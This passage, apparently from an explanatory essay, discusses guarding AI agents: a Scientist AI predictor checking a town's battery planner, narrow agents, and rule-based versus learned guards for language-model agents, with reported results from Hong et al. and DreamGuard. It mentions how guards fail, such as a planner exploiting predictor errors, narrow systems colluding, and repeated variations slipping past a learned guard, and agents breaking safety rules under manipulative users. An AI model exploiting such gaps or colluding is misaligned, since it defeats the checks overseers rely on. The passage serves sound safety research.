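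A second copy of the Predictor would not help as a guard here. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that one Scientist AI could guard another, which makes sense when a user asks a dangerous question and the guard asks a different one, about harm. But this planner has already chosen its schedule for its low predicted harm, and an identical copy would give the same answer to the same question. A separately trained guard would help to the extent that its errors differed, but two Predictors trained on the same records would probably make many of the same errors.

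Bengio's group still prefers an agent of this kind to one whose goals form during training. They would require every choice made outside the Predictor to follow explicit criteria that people have audited. The town's engineers could then read what the planner is maximising, log the schedules it rejected, limit how many it considers, or delete the planner and keep the Predictor. They couldn't do any of this if the goal were hidden in a network's weights. Also, if consequence-invariant training works, it won't have shaped the Predictor's mistakes to help the planner, though the planner may still find some by chance.

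This is a good reason to prefer explicit planning code, though it doesn't show that the code is safe. An auditor can understand and approve the instruction "maximise income with a predicted risk below 0.01%" without knowing which schedule it will produce. Bengio and colleagues said in 2026 that they had given sufficient conditions for their own analysis but had yet to work out what more capable scaffolds need.

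In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest the more modest option of keeping the agent narrow. Developers would train it for one task or on limited data, restrict its actions to that task, and use the Scientist AI as an additional check. The town's planner, for example, might be able to output only a table of 24 battery settings, with no access to email or the internet. They accept that this would not remove every risk, since several narrow systems could collude, but it would greatly reduce what a planner could do with any error it found.

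### Guards for today's language-model agents

Companies already use language models as agents that book flights, edit medical records and run code. Researchers have built guards for these agents that resemble small versions of the combinations above, and the results give some idea of what each kind can do.

Rule-based guards check an agent's action before it happens. For example, if an airline's agent tried to cancel a ticket, the guard would block it unless the ticket belonged to the user. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 safety and security requirements from three sets of test tasks and judged that code could enforce 74% of them. Nearly all of those needed only simple checks, such as comparing two names or asking the user to confirm. They then tested agents that had the requirements in their instructions, with and without a guard.

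| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without the guard | Success without the guard | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative user (50) | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

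With the guard, no run broke these rules, which was guaranteed because the guard rejects exactly the actions that the test counts as violations. The success rates are more informative, and they did not fall, although many people expect guards to get in the way. The improvements for the car and the medical records are statistically significant, while those for the airline are small enough to be chance. Hong and colleagues think the guard's error messages help the agent find a permitted way to finish the task. A language model wrote the medical requirements, so they may not match what a hospital would demand.

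The remaining 26% of requirements include keeping a neutral tone, not inventing facts, and judging whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Engineers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one, for example by blocking payment until the customer types the exact word "compensation". The cruder rule can be enforced, but it turns away people who phrase the request differently.

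Learned guards can respond to dangers that no written rule covers. Among them, *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the combinations in this section because it uses a learned world model. It trains a network to keep a compact summary of everything an agent has done, predict the state that would follow the agent's next action, and give separate scores for immediate danger and for danger that is building up. Training counts the steps shortly before a harmful action as partly dangerous, so the guard can learn to recognise a sequence that is going wrong.

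Suppose an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder, and later creates a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file. On tests of such sequences, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe cases. Each check took 25 milliseconds on average, whereas guards that use a language model to reread the history can take several seconds. When DreamGuard monitored agents as they worked, it reached a safety rate of 72.92% and preserved 90.38% of their usefulness. Lin and colleagues report that this was the best balance among the guards they compared.

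DreamGuard's thresholds were set using safe sequences only. This controls false alarms but does not limit how many dangers the guard misses, as with the robot filter of Seo and colleagues. Even the 96.3% figure means the guard acted too late, or not at all, in about one unsafe case in 27. Someone who could try many variations would have a good chance of finding one that it fails to stop in time.

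| | Rule-based guard | Learned guard |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Exact rules about each tool | Examples labelled safe or dangerous |
| What it can enforce | Any condition that code can check, every time | Nothing with certainty, but it makes many kinds of harm rarer |
| What gets past it | Anything the rules don't mention | Dangers unlike its examples, and actions chosen to deceive it |
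| Nearest counterpart | A verifier that checks outputs without a world model | A Predictor used as a guard |

A rule that tracks information could also stop the leak by blocking public links to anything marked confidential, whatever route the file had taken, but only if someone had marked the file. The town could use both kinds of guard. A rule would reject any command to discharge the battery below 2 MWh, and would work whenever the meter was right. A learned guard would check messages and other actions that are hard to describe in advance.

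Most developers would have to write such rules from scratch. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for agent safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no safety requirements. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.
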